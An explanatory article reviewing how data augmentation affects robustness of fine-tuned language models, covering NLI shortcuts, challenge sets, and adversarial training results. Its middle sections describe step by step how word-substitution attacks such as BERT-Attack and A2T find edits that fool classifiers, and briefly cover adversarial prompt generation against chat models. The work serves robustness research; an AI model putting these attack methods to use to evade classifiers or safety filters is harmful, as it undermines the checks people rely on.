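# Data augmentation for making fine-tuned language models robust: adversarial, syntactic, span-dropping and dataset-enlarging methods compared

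## What does it mean for a fine-tuned language model to be robust, and what can added training data change?

Data augmentation is the practice of making a training set larger or more varied without collecting new data. For text this can mean swapping words for synonyms, translating a sentence into German and back, deleting part of it, editing it so that its correct label changes, or having a language model write new examples. The technique came to language processing largely from computer vision, where cropping and flipping images is a standard part of training, as Feng, Gangal and colleagues note in *A Survey of Data Augmentation Approaches for NLP* (2021). Developers use it when they have too few examples, or when they want a robust model, meaning one that still answers correctly when its inputs differ from those in its training set. Robustness is hard to judge from ordinary test scores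 because a model can do very well on test data from the same source as its training data (in-distribution) and badly on data from a different source or built in a different way (out-of-distribution, or OOD).

### Fine-tuning and the word-overlap shortcut

Fine-tuned language models learn in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict parts of a very large body of text. BERT, a 2018 Google model that much of this research builds on, learned to fill in masked words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. Fine-tuning then trains the same model on examples of one task, each with its correct answer. The fine-tuning set is far smaller, and paid workers often write it, so it reflects their habits as well as the task.

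Researchers have studied the consequences closely in natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis. It labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* by Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) includes the premise "The lawyer saw the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor saw the lawyer". The correct label is neutral, because the actor may or may not have seen the lawyer. A model that only checks whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise will answer entailment.

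Relying on word overlap usually works on the training data. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted how often the word-overlap rule gives the right label in MNLI, a standard NLI dataset with 392,702 training pairs. The rule is right for 2,158 pairs and wrong for 261, so it is correct 89% of the time it applies. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can handle those with a second crude rule about negation, which leaves 128 exceptions. Min and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from how workers wrote the data, since reusing the premise's words is the easiest way to write a sentence that follows from it.

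In experiments by McCoy and colleagues, BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84% on MNLI's own test data but 0% on sentence pairs in which the subject and object are swapped. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports similar results for BERT-base, which scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% (plus or minus almost ten points) on pairs with full word overlap but no entailment.

Researchers call a pattern like this a shortcut or a spurious correlation. It predicts the label in the training set but is not part of the task as people understand it. Some cruder shortcuts rely on single words. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work showing that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples in SNLI, another NLI dataset. An ordinary test set has the same pattern,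 so using the shortcut also improves a model's test score.

If a shortcut and the real task fit the training data equally well, both have the same training loss. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, constructed an extreme case. Each of their examples has two numbers and an answer; the first number is always two less than the answer and the second always two more. "Add two to the first" and "subtract two from the second" both fit every example, and they give different answers only on inputs that break this pattern, such as (17, 5), where they give 19 and 3. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on this small dataset, scored 65.3% when the first rule defined the right answer and 34.7% when the second did. In such a case, the model's own biases determine which rule it follows. The model also affects the result in MNLI,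 a milder case, where a network that reads sentences through parse trees handled some of the exceptions better than two others with the same training data.

### Three measurements under one name

Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, give a definition that covers most uses of the word. A model *f* learns from inputs and labels that come from a distribution *D*. Its robustness is its accuracy on pairs from some other distribution *D′*:

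$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D'}\,\big[\mathbf{1}(f(x')=y')\big]$$

The indicator **1** equals one when the prediction is right and zero otherwise, so the formula gives the share of correct answers. The difference between *D* and *D′* is the distribution shift, and the meaning of "robustness" depends on which shift the experimenter picks.

In work on attacks, robustness means resistance to deliberate changes. An attack program searches a small neighbourhood Δ of an input *x* for the change that raises the model's loss ℓ the most:

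$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

In text, an adversarial example is an input with a few characters swapped or words substituted so that the model errs, even though the correct label should stay the same. Papers report accuracy on the edited inputs or the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack makes the model err. A lower rate means the model is more robust to that attack.

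Accuracy on a challenge set is a separate measure, which tests whether a model relies on a particular shortcut. A researcher who suspects a shortcut builds test examples on which it leads to the wrong answer. The examples need not resemble anything in the training set, and no program adapts them to the model under test. A low score is evidence that the model uses the shortcut, while a high score rules out only that shortcut and not others.

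Many practitioners care most about accuracy on text from another domain, where the task is the same but the text comes from a different source and wasn't designed to be hard. A change of genre alone can have little effect on accuracy. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, trained ESIM, a pre-BERT network, on five genres of English. It scored 72.3% on new text from those genres and 72.1% on five genres absent from training. Its accuracy fell to 60.7% on SNLI, a separate dataset that other workers had written from photo captions.

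### The datasets

Most of the NLI training data comes from two collections, SNLI and MNLI. To create SNLI's 570,152 pairs, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) showed workers a photo caption without the photo and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Williams and colleagues used the same procedure for MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides and government reports.

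HANS is a challenge set that McCoy and colleagues generated from templates to detect models that rely on the word-overlap rule or two narrower versions of it. Half of its 30,000 pairs are labeled entailment and half non-entailment, which covers both neutral and contradiction. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%, and an overall score near 50% usually combines a score near 100% on one half with a score near zero on the other. Crowdworkers were more consistent, scoring 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the rest.

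*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) poses the same problem for paraphrase detection. It contains 108,463 pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERT, fine-tuned on question pairs from the website Quora, scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33% on the Quora part of PAWS, where calling every pair a paraphrase would score 31%.

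A contrast set consists of an existing test example and slightly edited versions of it, usually with a different correct label. Gardner and colleagues had experts write contrast sets for ten datasets. On IMDb film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, while people scored about 94% on both. BERT's consistency, the share of sets in which it got the original and every edit right, was 77.8%. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a model's faults but cannot prove that it has none, because no expert can write every possible edit.

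Adversarial NLI consists of hypotheses that people wrote, over three rounds, to fool a model. When Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced the dataset in *Adversarial NLI*, RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, scored 31.1% on it after training on SNLI and MNLI.

| Dataset | Labels | Score without any skill |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | three, nearly balanced | 33% by guessing; 34% to 37% for the commonest label |
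| HANS | two, balanced | 50% |
| PAWS | two, unbalanced | 50% by guessing; 69% (Quora part) or 56% (Wikipedia part) for always answering "not a paraphrase" |
| Contrast sets | vary with the dataset | on IMDb, 50% by guessing, and 25% for consistency |
| Adversarial NLI | three, balanced | 33% |

### A gain on one measure can be a loss on another

In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa on SNLI in several ways. For each version, they measured ten out-of-domain scores and accuracy on SNLI test sentences with small edits. One version was also trained on a copy of the data altered by Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which replaces words with synonyms and randomly inserts, swaps and deletes words. Another was trained on less data instead, after a filter called AFLite removed the 90% of examples that were easiest for simple classifiers. The table shows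 averages of the published accuracies, in per cent, with the three HANS scores separated from the other seven.

| Training data | SNLI test | HANS | Seven other OOD scores | Edited SNLI sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.6 | 46.1 | 68.4 | 79.7 |
| SNLI plus EDA copies | 87.2 | 50.7 | 68.5 | 80.0 |
| SNLI plus MNLI | 87.8 | 50.8 | 68.7 | 80.0 |
| Filtered 10% of SNLI | 62.6 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 64.3 |

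Filtering raised the overall out-of-domain average from 61.7% to 65.8%, the best result of all, but cut accuracy on edited sentences by fifteen points. The entire rise in the average came from HANS. The seven other scores, which come from expert-written diagnostics and stress tests, did not change under any treatment, so an out-of-domain average of this kind largely measures reliance on one shortcut.

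The results were different for question answering with BERT. EDA raised accuracy on edited questions from 59.5% to 60.5% and lowered accuracy on six other question-answering datasets from 32.9% to 32.4%, but both changes are too small to support a conclusion. Filtering lowered accuracy on the other datasets to 21.4%. Measures of robustness do not always conflict, however. On handwritten digits, Gokhale and colleagues found that accuracy on new domains and resistance to attack rose together as the training set grew.

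A fine-tuned model can do well on one out-of-distribution test of a task and poorly on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models of up to 32 billion parameters on small samples of SNLI or MNLI, using two labels, so chance accuracy was 50%. OPT 30B, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS. They also tracked accuracy on seven outside test sets during training, subtracted what in-distribution accuracy alone would predict, and correlated the remainders between test sets. For some pairs of test sets, the correlation was positive in one model and negative in another, with no trend by model size or training set. They conclude that a claim about generalisation should be based on results from several test sets.

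### The training objective

Most augmentation methods fit one formula. Write (*x*, *y*) for an original example, (*x̃*, *ỹ*) for an augmented one, and *p*(·|*x*) for the probabilities that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the labels. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde x,\tilde y)\big]+\mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|\tilde x)\big)\big]$$

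where λ sets how much the augmented examples count and μ sets the weight of a consistency loss, a penalty for giving different predictions on two versions of the same input. Mixing new examples into the training set without further changes corresponds to μ = 0 and a λ equal to the ratio of new examples to old.

The loss ℓ is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

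$$\ell(x,y)=-\log p(y|x)$$

A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11; at 0.1 the loss is 2.30, so confident errors cost the most. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole sets of probabilities, *p* and *q*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{k}p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities for each label *k*, weighted by *p*. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the model assigns (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to the three NLI labels for a sentence pair and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) after a synonym swap. The divergence is 0.23. In the opposite direction it is 0.31, so some methods use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that is the same in both directions.

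The consistency loss needs no label, so it can be used with unlabelled text. Feng and colleagues describe a method called UDA that trains on pairs of an unlabelled input and its altered copy. The correct answer must be the same for both versions. Replacing "lawyer" with "attorney" throughout the earlier example is label-preserving, so the model's prediction should not change. Turning the hypothesis "The lawyer saw the actor" into "The actor saw the lawyer" under an unchanged premise is label-changing, because entailment becomes neutral. *ỹ* then differs from *y*, and a consistency loss would train the model to predict the wrong label. Wang and colleagues point out that preserving the label is a looser condition than preserving the meaning. For example, adding an irrelevant sentence to the end of a passage changes what the passage says, but not the answer to a question about it.

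The two kinds of change require opposite responses from a model. A model that ignored every small edit would be immune to synonym attacks but have a consistency of zero on label-changing contrast sets.

### How added examples help, and how they fail

Label-preserving examples can teach an invariance. If "lawyer" and "attorney" appear in otherwise identical pairs with the same label, treating them differently raises the model's loss. Other added examples break a correlation. A single example with input (17, 5) and answer 19 would distinguish the two arithmetic rules, since only one of them fits it. PAWS provides a more realistic example. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to BERT's training data raised its score on the Quora part of PAWS from 33% to 85% without lowering its score on ordinary Quora pairs. This is a large gain from a modest addition, but the added pairs came from the same generator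 as the test pairs.

New data can also cover inputs that the original set lacked. When Gokhale and colleagues added five other question-answering datasets to the training data, BERT's accuracy on the six unseen ones rose from 32.9% to 42.7%. Those datasets contained real questions from other sources, and augmentation has to approximate that variety without them. Altered copies can also act as a regulariser, keeping the model from fitting the quirks of individual training examples. For random noise, an old proof shows that training on noisy inputs amounts to adding a standard penalty on the model. It is uncertain how much of augmentation's benefit this explains. Feng and colleagues judged in 2021 that research on why augmentation works was mostly superficial, so the mechanism that a paper proposes for its own method is often a guess. Results can still help to choose between explanations, since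 breaking a correlation should produce a big gain on the matching challenge set and little elsewhere, whereas regularisation should produce small gains in many places.

The most common problem with added training examples is a wrong label. Wang and colleagues cite a check of several popular text attacks in which many edits that were supposed to preserve the label had changed it or left human raters divided. Edits meant to change the label can also leave it the same. Swapping subject and object usually turns entailment into neutral, but "the buyer met the seller" still entails "the seller met the buyer".

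A change can also be too narrow. In the RoBERTa experiment, adding EDA copies raised accuracy on sentences with synonym substitutions from 77.0% to 80.2% but lowered it on sentences with swapped characters from 81.3% to 77.7%. The model had been trained on altered words but not on altered spellings. The average in the table stayed nearly constant, so it doesn't show either effect.

Finally, the new text may be unlike anything people write. In Min and colleagues' data, automatic inversion turned "The carriage made a lot of noise" into "A lot of noise made the carriage". Whether such sentences do harm seems to depend on the model and on the amount. Min and colleagues' inverted sentences did not lower BERT's accuracy on MNLI, but the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that simple word edits such as EDA often make large language models worse, because they disturb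 usual word frequencies and the long-range connections within a text.

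## Does training on examples built to fool a model help beyond those examples?

Some augmentation methods add training examples that the model gets wrong. A program can find them by changing words in existing examples, or people can write them while watching the model's answers. Training on these examples usually makes a model harder to fool in the same way. But most text that a deployed classifier receives comes from people who aren't trying to fool it, so accuracy on ordinary text matters more for most uses.

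### How a word-substitution attack works

A word-substitution attack replaces words in a correctly classified example until the prediction changes. Researchers often test models against TextFooler, an attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced a faster one that uses one copy of BERT to fool another.

BERT-Attack begins by ranking the words of the input *S*. It hides each word behind a mask in turn and records how far the model's score *o* for the correct label *y* falls:

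$$I_{w_i}=o_y(S)-o_y(S_{\setminus w_i})$$

A large drop means the prediction depends on that word. On MNLI, attacks that began with the most important words cut accuracy to 7.9%, compared with 20.2% for attacks that chose words at random.

The program then takes the top-ranked word and uses a BERT without fine-tuning to predict which words would fit in its place. It leaves the original word visible, because with the word hidden "I like the cat" could just as easily become "I like the dog". A filter removes function words and, for sentiment tasks, antonyms, since BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms. The program tries the remaining candidates one at a time and stops as soon as one changes the prediction. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next-ranked word. In one film review, replacing "highly" with "inordinately"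 in "i highly recommend it" changed BERT's prediction from positive to negative. Across IMDb reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing an average of 4.4% of the words.

Attacks of this kind are slow because there are too many possible edits to try them all. A text of *N* words with *M* substitutes for each has (*M* + 1)^*N* − 1 altered versions, or about 7 × 10^20 for 20 words and 10 substitutes. Each attack therefore follows a rule of thumb, such as the word ranking above, but still has to run the target model hundreds of times per example. For an average IMDb review, BERT-Attack needed 454 runs and 16 seconds, TextFooler needed 1,134 runs and 42 seconds, and an older attack based on a genetic algorithm took 43 minutes. At 16 seconds each, attacking 20,000 training reviews takes almost four days, and the attacks have to be repeated once training has changed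 the model.

The altered text can also carry a wrong label. Li and colleagues give an example from MNLI with the premise "Some rooms have balconies" and the hypothesis "All of the rooms have balconies off of them", labeled contradiction. After the attack changed "Some" to "Many", BERT answered neutral, which the program counted as a successful attack. But neutral is a defensible answer, because many rooms having balconies does not rule out that all of them do. Training on this pair with its old label teaches the model a doubtful answer.

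Attacked examples whose labels no longer fit seem to be common in NLI. Li and colleagues showed people 100 original and 100 attacked examples from each of two datasets. On MNLI, the majority answer of three annotators matched the label for 90% of the originals and 70% of the attacked pairs. On IMDb, where changing one word seldom reverses the meaning of a long review, agreement fell only from 91% to 85%.

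### Training on attacked text

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on the examples their attack produced. On MNLI, its accuracy under a new attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.6%. The attack still succeeded on most inputs.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, studied the procedure more fully with an attack called A2T, which they designed to be cheap enough to run during training. Instead of hiding words one by one, A2T computes how sensitive the loss *L* is to the vector **e** that represents each word:

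$$I(x_i)=\big\|\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}L(\theta,x,y)\big\|_1$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values. A single forward and backward pass through the model gives this number for every word. A2T takes its synonyms from a stored table of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to keep synonyms close together. It rejects a replacement with a different part of speech, and it rejects the whole sentence if the meaning is too far from the original, as measured by DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDb reviews, and TextFooler took 17,268.

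Training starts with one pass through the original data. Before each of three further passes, the program shuffles the training set and attacks the current model until the number of adversarial examples reaches 20% of the set's size. Each adversarial example keeps the label of its original, and the model trains on the original and adversarial examples together. Attacking more of the data did not make BERT more robust on IMDb. The table gives Yoo and Qi's results for BERT in per cent, first after ordinary training and then after A2T training.

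| Measure | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the A2T attack | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| Success rate of TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's own test set | 94.0 → 94.5 | 85.4 → 85.6 | 96.3 → 96.7 | 90.3 → 90.2 |
| Accuracy on another source | 92.1 → 92.5 (Yelp) | 90.6 → 88.5 (Yelp) | 88.3 → 89.2 (IMDb) | 73.3 → 73.8 (MNLI) |

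Training with A2T protected models well against A2T itself but much less against TextFooler, although both attacks replace words with neighbours from similar tables. Yoo and Qi had set strict limits on how far A2T could change a text, and the trained model remained vulnerable to TextFooler, which had succeeded far more often than A2T before training. Some protection does carry over to other attacks. Across four of them, two models, four datasets and two versions of the training, the success rate fell in 59 of 64 comparisons, though many of these reductions were only one or two percentage points.

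Some of the protection on IMDb may also come from variety in the training data rather than from the attacks. Yoo and Qi trained BERT on the same number of back-translated reviews, without using any attack, and A2T's success rate fell from 42.9% to 33.1%. On SNLI, back-translation lowered the rate by only five points, compared with 38 for training with A2T.

Yoo and Qi report that A2T can improve accuracy on other domains. Accuracy rose in six of eight combinations of model and dataset, but always by less than one point, and BERT trained on Rotten Tomatoes lost more than two points on Yelp. The eight changes average 0.01 points, so average accuracy on new domains was almost unchanged despite a large gain in resistance to one attack. According to a study that Wang and colleagues cite, robustness to artificial changes in images may likewise bring little or no robustness to natural ones.

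Training on adversarial examples can reduce accuracy when the substitute words are poor. One variant of A2T takes replacements from a masked language model, as BERT-Attack does, and training on its output lowered accuracy on the dataset's own test set in all eight combinations. Accuracy on the other domain fell in seven of them, with an average change of −2.1 points. Yoo and Qi suspect that the language model often produces words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, which would give many of the new examples wrong labels.

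### Mixing examples to cover more of the space

Adversarial examples occupy isolated points in the huge space of possible edits. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, tried to cover the area between these points with a method called AMDA. It first adds adversarial examples to the training set, then repeatedly picks two examples at random and blends their representations and labels:

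$$\hat{x}=m\,x_i+(1-m)\,x_j,\qquad \hat{y}=m\,y_i+(1-m)\,y_j$$

Here *m* is a random weight between zero and one. Words cannot be averaged, so *x* is the vector that the model has computed for the text at layer 7, 9 or 12. With *m* = 0.7, mixing a positive review with an attacked negative review produces a vector that matches no actual text, and the model should rate it 70% positive and 30% negative. Embedding perturbation also alters vectors instead of words, but it moves an example in the direction that most increases the loss, while AMDA moves it towards another example.

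Si and colleagues tested the method with two attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, which takes its synonyms from a dictionary. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack on 488 IMDb reviews. The mixing used one vector for each whole text.

| Training | BERT, PWWS | BERT, TextFooler | RoBERTa, PWWS | RoBERTa, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.2 | 1.6 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial examples added | 25.8 | 3.1 | 24.8 | 12.5 |
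| Mixing only | 32.0 | 2.7 | 41.4 | 22.3 |
| AMDA (both) | 60.9 | 17.4 | 55.1 | 49.2 |

On clean reviews, every version scored between 96.7% and 97.8%. Adding adversarial examples alone did little here, and for RoBERTa, mixing ordinary examples worked better. Combining the two methods was best in every column, though TextFooler still fooled the best BERT model on most reviews. Gains were smaller on SST-2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, where RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.4% to 16.8%. Si and colleagues measured clean accuracy only on test data from the same source as the training data, so the results don't show whether AMDA helps on other domains. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) applies the idea to adapters, which are small trainable modules inside a larger model, and mixes the adapters instead of the examples.

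Si and colleagues' most useful result is that a fixed set of adversarial examples mostly reflects the quirks of the model it was built to fool, which makes it a poor measure of other models' resistance. Some researchers attack one model, save the examples that fool it and test every later model on them. Si and colleagues attacked BERT on IMDb with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy to 3.5%, and then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data with a different random seed. The new model had no defence, yet it scored 76.6% on the saved examples. When TextFooler attacked the new model directly, its accuracy fell to 1.6%.

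This affects how to read some of the A2T results. Yoo and Qi report that the A2T-trained BERT correctly classified 94% of a fixed set of TextFooler examples. The ordinary BERT scored zero, but only because the set consisted of examples that had fooled it. A fairer baseline would be a second ordinary BERT, which, judging by Si and colleagues' experiment, might score around 76% on IMDb. The attack success rates in the A2T table above do not have this problem, because Yoo and Qi ran a new attack against each trained model.

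The two papers also differ in when they generate the adversarial examples. A2T generates new ones before each pass to match the current model. When Si and colleagues did this with AMDA, RoBERTa's accuracy under PWWS on SST-2 fell from 41.9% to 28.8%. They suspect that examples made against a half-trained model are too easy. A2T trains on clean data for one pass before its first attack, which may reduce the problem, but neither paper tests this.

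### Recent work on machine-made attacks

In a more recent experiment, training on adversarial examples had mixed effects even on resistance to attack. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on three datasets in succession, to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. In one version, 10% of the training data was adversarial. After the third dataset, the A2T attack succeeded less often against this version on gender bias (26.4% against 33.1%) and slightly less often on political bias. It succeeded more often on hate speech, the first dataset in the sequence (25.3% against 21.6%). Turbal and colleagues conclude that early exposure to adversarial examples builds strong defences, but the hate speech figures do not support this.

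They also found that adding ordinary data can make a model easier to attack. They compared fine-tuning on 600 examples of a target dataset with fine-tuning first on 12,000 examples of a related one. The extra training raised the attack success rate in 25 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-2 on gender bias, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, but the attack success rate also rose, from 39.7% to 47.8%.

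Much of the current work on adversarial training concerns chat models, which should refuse harmful requests however they are phrased. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming, which generates varied prompts that target a model's weaknesses. Fine-tuning Llama 2-chat 7B on these prompts made it safer against them and against attacks from a different source, without reducing its general capabilities. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) uses a diffusion model to write prompts for training Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and also perturbs the prompts' embeddings. It measures how often attacks succeed and how helpful the models remain. Refusing is simpler to learn than labeling text correctly, because the right response to all of these prompts is much the same. Success at refusing is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training would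 help a classifier with unfamiliar text.

### Examples that people write against a model

A program that swaps synonyms can find only the errors that synonyms cause, whereas people can also use arithmetic, wordplay or knowledge of the world, and can check that the label is right. Nie and colleagues had people write the hypotheses for Adversarial NLI. Each worker saw a short passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but the model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers then checked each hypothesis that had fooled the model.

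The target in the first round was a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. In the next two rounds, it was a group of RoBERTa models also trained on the data from earlier rounds. Fooling the model became harder, with verified errors falling from 18% of all examples in the first round to about 8% in the second. The training set has 162,865 examples, including attempts that failed to fool the model, which nobody verified.

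The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent and shows how far the benefit of each round extends. Guessing would score 33% in each column.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
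| plus all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |

BERT scored zero on the first test set by design, because that set consists of its own errors. Each round of training data raised accuracy on its own test set by more than 12 points, but on the next round's test set by only about four. After two rounds of adversarial training, BERT still scored no better than chance on the third test set. Accuracy on SNLI and MNLI did not improve.

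More data alone could have produced some of these gains, so Nie and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size. Replacing part of the SNLI and MNLI data with adversarial examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the first round from 45.1% to 72.6%. Its accuracy on SNLI went from 92.5% to 92.3%, and on the two halves of the MNLI development data from 89.8% to 90.3% and from 89.7% to 89.6%. Because the adversarial examples greatly improved accuracy on adversarial tests and barely changed it elsewhere, they are a reasonable addition for a developer who expects hostile inputs.

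RoBERTa's results on stress tests, which other researchers had built to test particular weaknesses, are more encouraging. Adding Adversarial NLI to the training data raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and on antonyms by four to five points. Accuracy on negation, word overlap, length and spelling errors changed by less than one point. Numerical reasoning was also one of the tricks the workers used most, appearing in 38% of the first round's development examples and 32% of the second's. RoBERTa seems to have learned the skills that the workers chose to test.

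Part of the gain may come from a new shortcut. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, against 48.9% and 44.4% for the full model. They take this to mean that the test sets are very hard. It also means that in these rounds a model that cannot do the task, because it never sees the premises, still gets most of the improvement over guessing, presumably because workers phrase contradictions and entailments differently.

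### A randomised test on question answering

Comparing Adversarial NLI with SNLI doesn't control for differences such as passage length and who wrote the examples. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed these differences by assigning workers to groups at random. Each passage was the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and workers in every group wrote five questions about it and marked the answers in the text. One group tried to fool BERT, and another ELECTRA, a similar model. The third worked without a model. Everyone received the same basic pay, and the first two groups earned a bonus of $0.15 for each question the model got wrong. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

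Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the same passages. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random sample of all the questions written by workers trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. The last contained standard questions from the workers who had seen no model. They trained models on each set, alone and together with 23,100 existing questions.

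The table shows averages of the published exact-match scores, the percentage of questions for which a model gives exactly the marked answer. The "outside" scores cover twelve datasets from the MRQA shared task, whose texts include news, textbooks and biomedical articles. The "adversarial" scores cover three test sets that another team had built to fool three different models.

| Training questions | BERT, outside | RoBERTa, outside | RoBERTa, adversarial |
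|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 20.2 | 46.6 | 26.7 |
| Standard | 33.2 | 43.9 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial, random sample | 30.2 | 42.6 | 33.5 |
| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 23.4 | 38.0 | 32.8 |
| Existing + standard | 35.4 | 47.7 | 28.7 |
| Existing + random sample | 33.6 | 47.0 | 37.0 |
| Existing + those that fooled BERT | 29.3 | 42.2 | 36.9 |

RoBERTa scored eight to nine points higher on the adversarial tests after training on adversarial questions than after training on the same number of standard ones. On the outside datasets, it did better with standard questions. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT to the existing data lowered RoBERTa's average there from 46.6% to 42.2%. BERT improved with every addition because it started from a much lower level, but it improved most with standard questions. DROP, one of the twelve outside datasets, is itself adversarial and was an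 exception. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on it after training on the random sample and 24.4% after training on standard questions.

This is the strongest evidence against adversarial data as a general remedy, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. It also shows that keeping only the questions that fooled the model further reduces performance on outside datasets. The random sample, written by the same workers under the same incentives, beat the selected set on those datasets for both models and matched it on the adversarial ones.

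One possible reason is the mix of questions. In development sets of equal size, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random adversarial sample and 50 among questions that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus moved on to other kinds of question. A model trained on their questions sees few about dates, although these are common in ordinary use. Errors in the data may also contribute. A question with a wrongly marked answer also counts as fooling the model, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers existing questions to edit, which would keep the mix of topics closer to normal.

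### More rounds and more models

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round against each model. In a single round, workers may find a few weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. If the model learned from each round, they would have to look for new ones. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with twenty rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make so many rounds affordable, they used only ten passages and two labels, entailed or not entailed.

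Three separate groups of workers wrote 550 hypotheses per round. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and the third tried to fool one that was trained on the group's verified data after every round. At least three other people labelled each hypothesis, and Wallace and colleagues discarded any whose labels didn't clearly agree, which left about 7,000 examples per group. For the test, researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten passages without a model and kept 979.

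For the first four rounds, ordinary data, written by workers without a model to fool, produced the best results. Its benefit then levelled off, while data written against the changing model continued to help. By round twenty, the model trained on this adversarial data reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value because of the size of the advantage. The adversarial examples were also more varied and contained fewer shortcuts. A model that saw only the hypotheses could predict 69.7% of their labels, compared with 75.4% in the ordinary data.

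With enough rounds, adversarial training still did better even though the test questions were not adversarial, which answers part of the objection to adversarial data. Wallace and colleagues then tested the three final models on HANS and on the part of MNLI with unfamiliar genres. All three performed about as well as the model they had started from. Twenty rounds had improved RoBERTa considerably on ten passages, but not measurably on inference elsewhere.

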